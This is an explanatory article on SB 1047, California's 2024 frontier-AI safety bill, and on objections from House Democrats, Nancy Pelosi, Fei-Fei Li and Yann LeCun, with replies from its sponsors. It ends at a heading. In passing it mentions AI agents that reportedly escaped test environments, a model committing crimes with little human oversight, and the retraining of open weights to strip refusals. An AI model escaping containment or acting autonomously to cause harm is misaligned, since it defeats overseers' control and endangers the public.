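# Opposition to California's SB 1047 from House Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and AI academics, and the sponsors' replies

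## What would SB 1047 have done, and who opposed it from outside the industry?

Senate Bill 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. It would have required any company spending more than $100 million on training a model to test it for dangerous capabilities, publish a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as an attack with a biological weapon. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

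Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Opponents who spoke as legislators or scientists included Democrats in California's US House delegation, among them former Speaker Nancy Pelosi, and two of the best-known AI researchers, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. Many of their objections were to particular clauses, several of which Wiener rewrote during the debate.

### The models it covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final version sent to the governor, defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The developer would reasonably assess that cost using average cloud prices at the start of training. *All Eyes on Sacramento*, Scott Kohler's 2024 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traces the computing threshold to President Biden's executive order on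 AI. No existing model had reached the $100 million threshold in late August 2024, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*.

A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained someone else's finished model on additional data, would also have counted as a developer if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million doing so. A company below either figure would have had no duties under the bill. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have reset the operation counts every year, but the dollar amounts could have changed only with inflation.

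The duties extended to "derivatives" of a covered model, which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The definition is awkwardly worded. Read literally, it includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude cheaper modifications. But a separate clause required developers to assess the risks of "post-training modifications", including fine-tuning, with no minimum cost.

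Everything in the bill hung on the term "critical harm". It meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
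- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm. Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

### What developers would have had to do

Some duties would have begun before training. A developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the model's training and the operation of the model and any derivatives "controlled by a developer". That last phrase became central to the dispute over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

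The bill would also have required the developer to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe the tests for critical harm, the safeguards and the conditions that would trigger a shutdown, in enough detail for a third party to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have demanded the full one.

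Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill would have prohibited release if an "unreasonable risk" remained. The developer would have made that judgment itself, without needing official approval, and sent the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of release and every year after that. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance annually. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters.

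The attorney general would have been the main enforcer, able to sue for damages, a court order or civil penalties. Civil penalties would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, they would have been capped at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later violations at 30 per cent. For a model just over the threshold, the caps would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

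Two other parts of the bill drew less criticism. The first would have barred developers from preventing employees from taking safety concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, and from retaliating against those who did. It also protected contractors and unpaid advisers, and it covered warnings about models too small to fall under the rest of the bill. The second was CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's statement after the veto, describes the bill as having "established" the cluster, but the enrolled text would only have created a 14-member consortium to design one, and only if a later budget paid for it.

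### The sponsors

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsors are outside organisations that help draft it and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS Action Fund), the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research non-profit; Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy; and Economic Security California Action, an economic-policy advocacy group.

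The Action Fund's lobbying is easier to document than its role in drafting the bill. Nathan Calvin, its senior policy counsel, explained and defended the August changes clause by clause in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, some days before the amended text was public. That suggests close contact with Wiener's office. But Calvin says Wiener made the amendments after talks with companies, academics and open-source developers, and does not say which passages the Fund's staff wrote.

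### The amendments of 15 August

Wiener announced many changes to the bill on 15 August, as it cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Five of them are relevant to the critics' arguments.

Earlier versions of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers. The bill had included a state entity for that purpose since at least March, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Wiener removed the Division and gave its main remaining tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. But the bill kept a Board of Frontier Models and expanded it from five members to nine, so accounts that describe the change as "no new agency" are right only about the Division. The board would have had to approve the agency's regulations, and one of its seats was for the open-source community.

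An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The amended version instead required an ordinary statement to the attorney general, and according to Calvin the bill created no new criminal liability.

The bill now allowed civil penalties only for actual harm or an imminent threat. The attorney general could still ask a court, before any harm occurred, to order a developer to stop, although Calvin notes that California courts grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

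Amendments changed the standard of conduct throughout the bill from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Reasonable care is the usual test in negligence law and means acting as a reasonable person would have in the same position. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. None of these factors would have been conclusive.

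*Fine-tuning.* The $10 million floor was new, and no agency could lower it.

The package did add some requirements. Developers would have to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, which previously would have gone only to the Division, and auditors would face binding rules and penalties for misrepresentation. But the package mostly made the bill less strict, and Kohler reports that some advocates called the result a watered-down compromise.

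Calvin was an interested party, but the enrolled text supports the overview on all five points. The overview is less precise on a smaller point. Calvin writes that CalCompute was moving to the University of California, but the legislature asked only for "reasonable efforts" to place it there.

### The opponents and the order of events

Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, was the most persistent House critic. She argued against the bill in three letters, one of them with Anna Eshoo, whose district included much of Silicon Valley. Pelosi represented San Francisco, the city that Wiener represented in the state senate. Li, a Stanford computer scientist, co-directed the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both of whom supported the bill.

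The two scientists were only partly outside the industry. LeCun was a professor at New York University but also chief AI scientist at Meta, which was lobbying against the bill. Li had founded a start-up, World Labs, which Kohler mentions as a reported venture. Both therefore had a more direct stake in the outcome than the House members did, though this doesn't refute their arguments about open research.

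The August changes reached the public in stages. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions dated 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, so the amendments announced on 15 August had no official text for four days.

| Date in 2024 | Event | Latest official text |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | Li publishes an op-ed against the bill in *Fortune* | 3 July |
| 7 August | Lofgren writes to Wiener | 3 July |
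| 11 August | Wiener replies | 3 July |
| 15 August | Eight California House Democrats, Lofgren among them, write to Newsom; Wiener announces the amendments | 3 July |
| 16 August | Pelosi issues a statement against the bill | 3 July, with changes announced |
| 19 August | Lofgren and Eshoo send a further letter | 19 August, published the same day |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes the bill | 22 August |
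| 29 August | The Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes | 22 August |
| September | LeCun posts against the bill on social media | Enrolled text, 3 September |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill | Enrolled text |

Li's op-ed and Lofgren's first letter therefore addressed a bill that still had the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause and the "reasonable assurance" standard, so it would be unfair to fault either for ignoring concessions that Wiener had not yet made. Pelosi could have known about the concessions but could not have read them as bill text, while LeCun had the final text.

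Calvin's list of August changes does not include two features that the critics attacked: the $100 million threshold and the limit on shutdown to models under the developer's control. Both were apparently already in the version that Li and Lofgren read.

Pelosi kept criticizing the bill after the Assembly vote, as KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* reported. Reports of the vote total differ. Ghaffary (2024), writing for Bloomberg, gave 41 to 9, CalMatters (2024) gave 48 to 15, and KQED gave both 41 to 9 and 41 to 16. Senator Scott Wiener's release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave 49 to 15.

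The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) records the official vote as 48 to 16. The lowest count in the press, 41 to 9, leaves out seven ayes and seven noes that members added after the vote, as the Assembly's rules allowed with unanimous consent.

Opposition in the Senate grew over the summer even as the bill became milder. Senators first passed it on 21 May by 32 to 1, with seven not voting, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). On 29 August the vote was 29 to 9, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Some of the new no votes may have come from senators who did not vote in May, and the totals don't show how many senators were influenced by Pelosi or Lofgren. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, leaving him three weeks to decide.

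## Would the bill have damaged open-source AI and university research?

Li and LeCun predicted that SB 1047 would damage open-source AI and, as a result, university research. Universities and start-ups rarely train very large models themselves. They download models published by richer organisations, so they would suffer if those organisations stopped publishing them.

In an op-ed for *Fortune* (2024), which appeared on 6 August, Li made five claims:

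- The bill would hold developers liable when other people misused their models.
- It would force a "kill switch" on every model above a certain size, which would "devastate the open-source community".
- It would deal a "death knell" to academic AI, because students and researchers depend on open-weight models.
- Its threshold was arbitrary.
- It ignored harms such as bias and deepfakes.

*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), an article sympathetic to the bill, reports that LeCun asked in June whether it would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". The article also quotes his warning that without open-source AI there would be "no academic research on large models" and that "AI start-ups will just die", though Meta would be fine.

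### The "kill switch"

Li was mistaken about the shutdown requirement. It had at first worried open-source developers, but Wiener amended it before Li wrote. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, quotes an earlier amendment that limited shutdowns to copies of a model on machines within the developer's "custody, control, or possession".

Five days after Li's op-ed, Wiener (2024) answered the same complaint from Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that the shutdown duty covered only a model in the developer's possession. Once a company had open-sourced a model, it was "no longer responsible for being able to shut down the model".

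Two scientists addressed the same correction to Li directly. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, did so in an open letter. *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), published in *Fortune* on 15 August, replied that Wiener's side had written the exception specifically so that open-source developers could comply. A note beneath the article discloses that Wiener's office helped to place it.

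A second shutdown clause, which drew less attention, would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off any customer using enough computing to train a covered model. CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, complained about this other "kill switch" on 9 August. Under the clause, a company or university training a very large model on rented machines could have lost its service. But nobody would have gained the power to erase a model from a student's computer, which was the fear Li described.

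### Liability for other people's misuse

Li wrote that after any misuse the bill "holds liable the party responsible and the original developer", and that "budding coders" could not predict every use of their models. Both statements were too broad. The bill placed no duties on people who misused a model, who would have remained subject to existing law. A developer would have been liable for its own failure to meet the bill's requirements. Those requirements applied only to developers of covered models, so a budding coder without $100 million to spend would not have had to meet them.

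Developers also did not have to foresee every use. Marcus pointed out that the duties concerned only critical harms, and that developers had to take reasonable precautions against them but did not have to guarantee success. The version that Li read still used the stricter-sounding phrase "reasonable assurance", but Lovely quotes its definition, which did not require "full certainty or practical certainty". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the amended bill apparently written by its supporters, adds that judges would often have asked whether the harm would have happened without the developer's actions.

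Li had a better point about modified models, because a developer's responsibility did extend to some versions that other people made. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, described the July text as treating a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used less than 3×10^25 operations. At that stage, there was no minimum cost for the fine-tuning. At least under the California Legislature's final text, a developer could not have used its licence terms to avoid liability either, because the text voided any contract that shifted liability under the bill to users in exchange for access to a model.

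### A worked example

Suppose a company spends $150 million and more than 10^26 operations training a model, then publishes the weights (the trained parameters). One user fine-tunes the model for $2 million and another for $12 million. The bill's final text would have divided responsibility as follows.

| Version | Who has duties under the bill? | Who must be able to shut it down? |
|---|---|---|
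| The original | The company | The company, but only for copies it controls |
| $2 million fine-tune | The company, which must test before release for dangerous modifications; the user has none | Nobody, unless the company controls the copy |
| $12 million fine-tune, under 3×10^25 operations | The company, because this version is a derivative; the user has none | Nobody, unless the company controls the copy |
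| $12 million fine-tune, 3×10^25 operations or more | The user, as developer of a new covered model | The user, for copies the user controls |

Spending more than $10 million would not by itself have made the second user a developer. The bill's main thresholds, $100 million and 10^26 operations, imply a price of $1 million for every 10^24 operations. At that price, $12 million buys 1.2×10^25 operations, less than half of what the bill required, so the company would have remained responsible for the version the user had spent $12 million on. Responsibility would have passed to the user only if computing had become about 60 per cent cheaper.

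The $2 million version falls outside the final text's literal definition of "derivative", but the company's duty to test for the risks of fine-tuning would still have covered it. The July text was worse for the company because a cheap fine-tune plainly counted as a derivative.

To hold the company liable for a disaster in any of these cases, the attorney general would have had to show that it had broken a duty, for example by failing to take reasonable care.

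### What publishing the weights makes impossible

The example also shows why correcting Li about the kill switch does not settle the open-source objection. The company cannot control other people's copies after publishing the model, so it must finish all its work on safeguards beforehand. It can train the model to refuse to help with a weapon, but anyone with the weights can retrain it to remove those refusals. The bill listed "removing safeguards" among the modifications that developers had to consider.

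A company that keeps its weights private can watch for suspicious requests, block users and repair a safeguard that fails. If a model would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm without its safeguards, the company might therefore have been able to offer it lawfully through a website but not to publish the weights. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that harmful actions could be traced to a model or its derivatives. That is difficult when the copies are on strangers' machines, though the bill required it only "to the extent reasonably possible".

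Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which work on open models, told Wiener on 8 August that they supported responsible development but wanted changes so that the bill "does not harm the open-source community". Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported a fear that greater liability would discourage companies like Meta from publishing weights at all, which would hurt start-ups that cannot afford to train their own models.

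Bengio accepted that the bill would constrain open release, and defended it for that reason. His example was an open model that people were using to generate child pornography against its developer's terms. Nobody could recall the model once it was public. For open models much more advanced than those of 2024, he wrote, compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise". He wanted a democratic process, rather than the most reckless company, to decide how much risk was acceptable. Wiener's letter and Marcus's reply address the shutdown duty but not this harder question.

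Even so, the restriction was much narrower than LeCun suggested when he predicted that open-source AI would die. A company could still have published a model if it posed no unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, even after others modified it. The bill would have ended open release only if most future large models were that dangerous, which LeCun denied, or if companies stopped publishing safe models out of legal caution. The second possibility is plausible, since no court had said what reasonable care meant for open weights, but neither Li nor LeCun offered evidence that companies would react that way.

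### Academic research and the threshold

Li conceded that university models fell below the threshold. She was concerned about the supply of open models, and also that the bill would apply to universities if governments later gave them enough money to train very large models.

That second concern had some basis for private universities such as Stanford. The final text is less clear about public ones. It defined a developer as a "person", and its definition of a person ended with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that the University of California might have been exempt. In any case, a university spending $100 million on one model would have been in a very different position from the students Li described. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that charities, public bodies and coalitions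 of researchers also train large models, but that the bill was written as though only large companies did.

Marcus replied to Li that companies able to spend $100 million were "not exactly 'little-tech'". He was right about who would have had to comply, but he did not address Li's argument that the bill would hurt small companies and laboratories indirectly, by cutting off their access to models made by large ones. Wiener cited CalCompute as evidence that the bill would help innovation, though the cluster still had no funding.

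Li described the threshold as a certain amount of computing power "or" a cost of $100 million, but the bill required both. Wiener defended the focus on the largest models, which he said had "the greatest potential for both benefit and harm". Cost is only a rough guide to danger, since a cheaper specialised model could be more hazardous than an expensive general one. The threshold was arbitrary to that extent, but it also meant that the bill didn't cover most of the people Li wanted to protect.

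She was right that SB 1047 did not address bias and deepfakes. Wiener answered that California usually handles such problems in separate bills, and his letter listed nine then before the legislature, including bills on sexual deepfakes, deceptive election material and automated decision tools. "You can't do everything in one bill," he told Goldman in July. This answers the charge of neglect, although passing SB 1047 would not have guaranteed that the other bills passed.

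### Was the risk an illusion?

LeCun also rejected the reason for the bill. Around the start of July 2024, he attributed the regulation of AI research to "the illusion of 'existential risks' pushed by a handful of delusional think tanks", as quoted in The Stack's *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech*.

On 9 September 2024, after the bill had passed, Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reported that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta supported it. LeCun returned to the subject two days later. According to VentureBeat, he wrote that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed their "inexperience, naïveté on how difficult the next steps in AI will be", and said they overestimated their employers' lead.

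The charge about existential risk applied more to some of the bill's supporters than to the bill itself. The bill's definition of critical harm did not require a threat to humanity's survival. Wiener told Lofgren that the focus was on harms such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid, not "Terminator" scenarios. But the definition also covered crimes committed by a model acting with little human oversight, which is closer to what LeCun was dismissing.

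Some AI investors also called the risks science fiction. Four professors replied on 7 August 2024, in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, that the risks were uncertain in nature and timing but "probable and significant enough" to justify testing. Some could appear "within years, rather than decades", they wrote. They called the bill "remarkably light-touch" because it had no licensing system, relied on companies' own assessments and did not impose strict liability (liability without fault).

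The four professors also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But companies would have had to pay for tests and audits whether or not the danger was real, which weakens this argument. The professors did not discuss open-weight models, so their letter does not answer Li's main concern.

The CAIS Action Fund does not appear to have published a direct reply to either Li or LeCun. The closest to one was Dan Hendrycks's remarks to Bloomberg, which Goldman reported in July. Hendrycks, who led the Center for AI Safety, said that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". He added that most companies were already testing their models under President Biden's executive order, and that the bill would stop a later president from undoing this. Calvin explained the August amendments, but Wiener, Marcus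 and Bengio publicly addressed the scientists' arguments.

### How AI researchers divided

The signatures on the *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* cannot establish LeCun's claim that most AI scientists opposed the bill. One September version had 228 entries, at least four of them duplicates, and founders, investors and engineers made up much of the list. Nine signatories gave a professor's title, six of them at Californian universities. LeCun, one of the nine, signed as a professor at New York University and did not mention Meta.

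Some of the nine were prominent in the field, and several raised specific concerns. Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley wrote that open models were essential to research "including work on AI safety". Surya Ganguli of Stanford wanted the state to regulate uses of AI without making people "scared to develop and release open source models".

California academics also organised a separate statement in August. CalChamber reported, without giving a total, that faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses had signed it, along with postdoctoral researchers and students, but apparently no faculty, from Stanford and the University of Southern California. The signatories objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting" and argued that the bill's exceptions for open-weight models were insufficient. They were more careful than Li on the second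 point, because they acknowledged that the bill had exceptions.

In their joint release on the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the three sponsors claimed the support of "over 70 academic researchers", including Bengio and Hinton. Seventy is far more than nine, but campaigners collected both sets of names from people who already agreed with them, and the sponsors' figure may include researchers who were not professors. The totals can't be compared without the number of signatures on the August statement. The lists do show that distinguished researchers disagreed, and that neither side could fairly dismiss the other as ignorant of the technology.

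### LeCun's forecast two years later

LeCun gave no dates in his September 2024 post, but he clearly expected progress to be harder and slower than the employees did. Progress in mathematics and software has been very fast. As of late 2026, leading models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

LeCun had by then made an exception for coding and mathematics. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he said that language models were "only smart in two areas", coding and mathematics, where they could invent new things "a little bit". He argued that AI can improve unusually easily in those fields because computers can check the answers automatically.

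He still expects human-level AI to take much longer than two or three years. He has left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems meant to predict what happens in physical surroundings. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers language models a dead end, partly because they cope badly with the real world.

LeCun's opinion of the dangers of AI has barely changed. He told a UN audience that fears about cyberattacks and biological weapons were "very widely overstated", and compared restricting access to AI with restricting the printing press. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that on 1 October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, he blamed leaky test environments for recent incidents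 in which AI agents escaped them.

Park Ji-eun of iNews24 (2026) reported that LeCun, speaking in Seoul on 12 October, called an AI takeover science fiction and said that developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. That argument is reasonable for a model that stays on its developer's servers but poor for the open-weight models he champions, because anyone who downloads the weights can reverse the fine-tuning.

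## Why did House Democrats and Pelosi want the bill stopped?

California House Democrats argued mainly that nobody could yet test reliably for the dangers SB 1047 addressed, that the bill neglected harms AI was already causing, that it would drive companies away, and that Congress should handle the issue. They also repeated the scientists' objections about open-source models and the "kill switch".

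### Three letters and a statement

Lofgren made the first three arguments in her letter to Wiener of 7 August 2024, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that she rarely commented on state bills but felt obliged to because the science committee was responsible for AI and SB 1047 was moving faster than she had expected. She supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, but urged the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

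In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener called the complaint about speed "somewhat puzzling". He had published an outline in September 2023, and the bill had since passed five committees and a floor vote. He said her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns.

On 15 August, before the Assembly had voted, eight House Democrats wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) names them as Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They admitted it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on state legislation, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a reprint of a *San Francisco Chronicle* report.

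Much of their case came from Lofgren's first letter, but they added a concern about privacy. They wrote that developers could hardly guarantee how people would use a model without undermining users' rights. This is a fair concern about models that run on a company's own servers, where detecting misuse can mean examining what users type. The sponsors' published reply did not address it.

Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, had already issued his own statement, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce dates to 13 August. Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* reproduces it. He agreed "wholeheartedly" that AI needed legislation, but thought this bill would be ineffective and punish entrepreneurs and small businesses. He wanted clear labels on AI-generated products first, then stronger privacy law and antitrust rules. These measures would have done little to prevent a biological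 attack or the sabotage of a power grid.

In a statement on 16 August, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and "more harmful than helpful". She described the work that President Biden and Congress were doing on AI, including a bipartisan House task force led by two Californians, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte. On the bill itself, she relied on others. She cited Lofgren's concerns, linked to the eight members' letter, and referred readers to Li, whom she called "California's top AI academic", with a link to the *Fortune* op-ed.

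Pelosi's statement added her authority to the opposition but contained no new evidence and no analysis of the bill's clauses. All three documents she cited predated the August amendments.

The last and most detailed letter came on 19 August, when Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, to oppose the bill even as amended. They attached a memo by the science committee's Democratic staff about the amendments. They acknowledged "great improvements" and welcomed the new public reporting requirements, but they still objected to the bill's basic design. They wanted to prevent attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make those weapons, an idea they said the eight members had already put to Newsom.

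They also feared that a law covering only a few large companies would let those companies influence the regulators and entrench their own position. That can happen in any regulated industry. But to prevent it, they wanted legislators to find ways for small firms to comply with the same requirements as large ones, while SB 1047 exempted small firms altogether.

### Was the science of testing too young?

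Lofgren wrote that AI safety science was "still in its infancy" and that developers had no standardised tests for determining with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm. She also said that the bill required companies to "adhere" to guidance that "does not yet exist" from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body.

The California Legislature's final text was weaker than that, requiring developers only to "consider industry best practices and applicable guidance" from NIST and other reputable bodies. A developer could have read NIST's advice, rejected some of it and still complied, as long as it took reasonable care. The text also did not list NIST's guidance among the factors for judging reasonable care.

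Lofgren was reading the July version of the bill, so the final wording can't prove that she misread it. Wiener did not dispute the word "adhere" in his reply, but Sunny Gandhi, a vice-president of the bill's co-sponsor Encode Justice, did in *Setting the Record Straight*, his answer to Pelosi and the eight members the week after they spoke out. He wrote that the bill did not make NIST's guidance mandatory and that NIST had already released the guidance in July.

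His second point was only partly right. The document was *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), an initial draft for public comment from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST. Wiener had more accurately called it a "detailed draft". It told developers to list the ways malicious people might misuse a model, estimate its abilities before building it, protect it from theft and test it before release. But it contained no standard test or pass mark, and it left each developer to decide how much risk was unacceptable.

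The institute also acknowledged that methods for evaluating safeguards were "nascent" and that developers lacked effective ways to check whether safeguards would work under real conditions. A low-cost test might suggest a dangerous ability that a more realistic test would not confirm. Some of the necessary expertise was scarce or secret, and evaluators could not safely imitate a real attacker. The guidelines were still voluntary and under consultation in early 2025, when NIST asked for comments on a second draft by 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

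Lofgren was right about the state of the science. Even Brookings, a think tank that rebutted misconceptions about the bill, acknowledged that it was hard to uncover all of a language model's abilities and that best practices for doing so were still developing.

This was not necessarily a reason to stop the bill. Wiener argued that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything, and that the bill's references to outside guidance would let its requirements develop with the science. He and Gandhi also pointed out that the largest companies had already promised the White House they would do this kind of testing. These are good answers to the claim that companies could not comply. Under a reasonable-care standard, a court could not have expected a developer to run a test that did not yet exist.

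They are less convincing about the ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk". A company might have run every available test and still not known whether its model posed such a risk. Cautious companies could have delayed safe models, while others could have used the uncertainty to justify releasing dangerous ones. Audits and published protocols would have exposed some poor judgments, but companies would still have lacked the measurements they needed to judge the risk.

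Lofgren and Eshoo overreached when they cited a 2023 paper as having debunked reports of surprising new abilities in AI models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* argued that apparently sudden jumps in performance often result from how researchers score the tests, but it did not show that the models lacked the abilities.

### Hypothetical and demonstrated harms

Lofgren complained that the bill was "heavily skewed" towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. The eight members repeated most of this.

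Wiener had a strong answer to the charge of neglect. He wrote that California had begun the session with more than 50 AI bills and that about 30 were still under consideration, some of them opposed by the same technology companies as SB 1047. Newsom later signed 17 AI bills, the lawyer Tony Samp told Roll Call, on subjects such as deepfakes, labelling and data transparency. Gandhi agreed that the state needed rules for immediate harms but said that choosing between those rules and SB 1047 was a false choice.

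The dispute over evidence was harder to settle in August 2024. Wiener cited warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic about biological and other weapons. He also cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create new pathogens. Gandhi went further, writing that AI systems had "already provided practical assistance" with acquiring biological weapons.

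Experiments published that year gave Gandhi little support. In January 2024, RAND researchers reported that teams planning a simulated biological attack did not produce significantly more viable plans when they used a language model than when they used the internet alone. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and those with access to GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lofgren was therefore right that there was little evidence of models enabling mass casualties.

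But both experiments used models below the bill's threshold, so they could not show what the larger models it covered would be able to do. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, whose paper on open models Lofgren cited, had concluded that there was too little research to establish how much risk such models added, so their paper was not evidence that the risk was low.

By 2025 the developers were less confident that their models were safe in this respect. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. In July OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, an expert assessment chaired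 by Bengio and backed by some 30 governments, noted that several developers had added safeguards for this reason. It also said it was hard to tell how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and equipment still held attackers back.

The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct than the evidence on biological danger, which still concerns what models might enable. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and the attackers broke into a small number of their targets. This espionage fell well short of a critical harm as the bill defined it, but it makes misuse of this kind hard to call hypothetical.

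The U.S. AI Safety Institute gave some support to Lofgren and Eshoo's proposal to control physical tools, noting in its July draft that controls on physical materials might matter much more than an AI model's abilities. Eshoo had introduced a bill in 2023 to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, but Congress had not passed it. Such controls would work whichever model an attacker used, including a foreign one. But they would do nothing about cyberattacks, which need no laboratory, and a state could adopt them alongside safeguards on AI models.

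### Would companies leave California?

California had a great deal to lose if AI companies moved away, since by Newsom's count it had 32 of the world's 50 leading ones. Lofgren saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. She cited Meta's recent decision to withhold an advanced model from Europe because of what she called Europe's "precautionary rules".

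Wiener replied that moving would not exempt a company from the bill. Its duties applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they had developed the model, so a company could avoid them only by giving up business in the world's fifth-largest economy. He wrote that people had wrongly made the same prediction about the state's privacy law. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies regional economies, as saying that Silicon Valley "isn't going away because of reasonable regulation".

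The argument about headquarters fails because the final text's definition of a developer gave companies no advantage for moving to Texas. The definition has no geographical limit and does not include the phrase "doing business", so the exact reach of the law would have depended on a court's view of California's jurisdiction.

Lofgren's example was about withholding a product, which Wiener did not discuss separately. The bill's structure supported him here, because its duties began before training and applied to public release anywhere. A company with other business in California could not have avoided them just by keeping one model away from Californians. The comparison with Meta was also loose. Meta blamed Europe's unpredictable regulatory environment, but its main dispute there was over using people's posts as training data, and Europe had not asked it to test for catastrophic harm.

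Even so, companies might have responded in ways Wiener's answer doesn't cover, such as publishing fewer models or building new laboratories elsewhere. The record of one privacy law can't rule that out, and Lofgren offered no estimate of how likely it was. She and Eshoo had a stronger point about enforcement. California could do little if a developer with no business in the state published a dangerous model that Californians could download.

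### Should California have waited for Congress?

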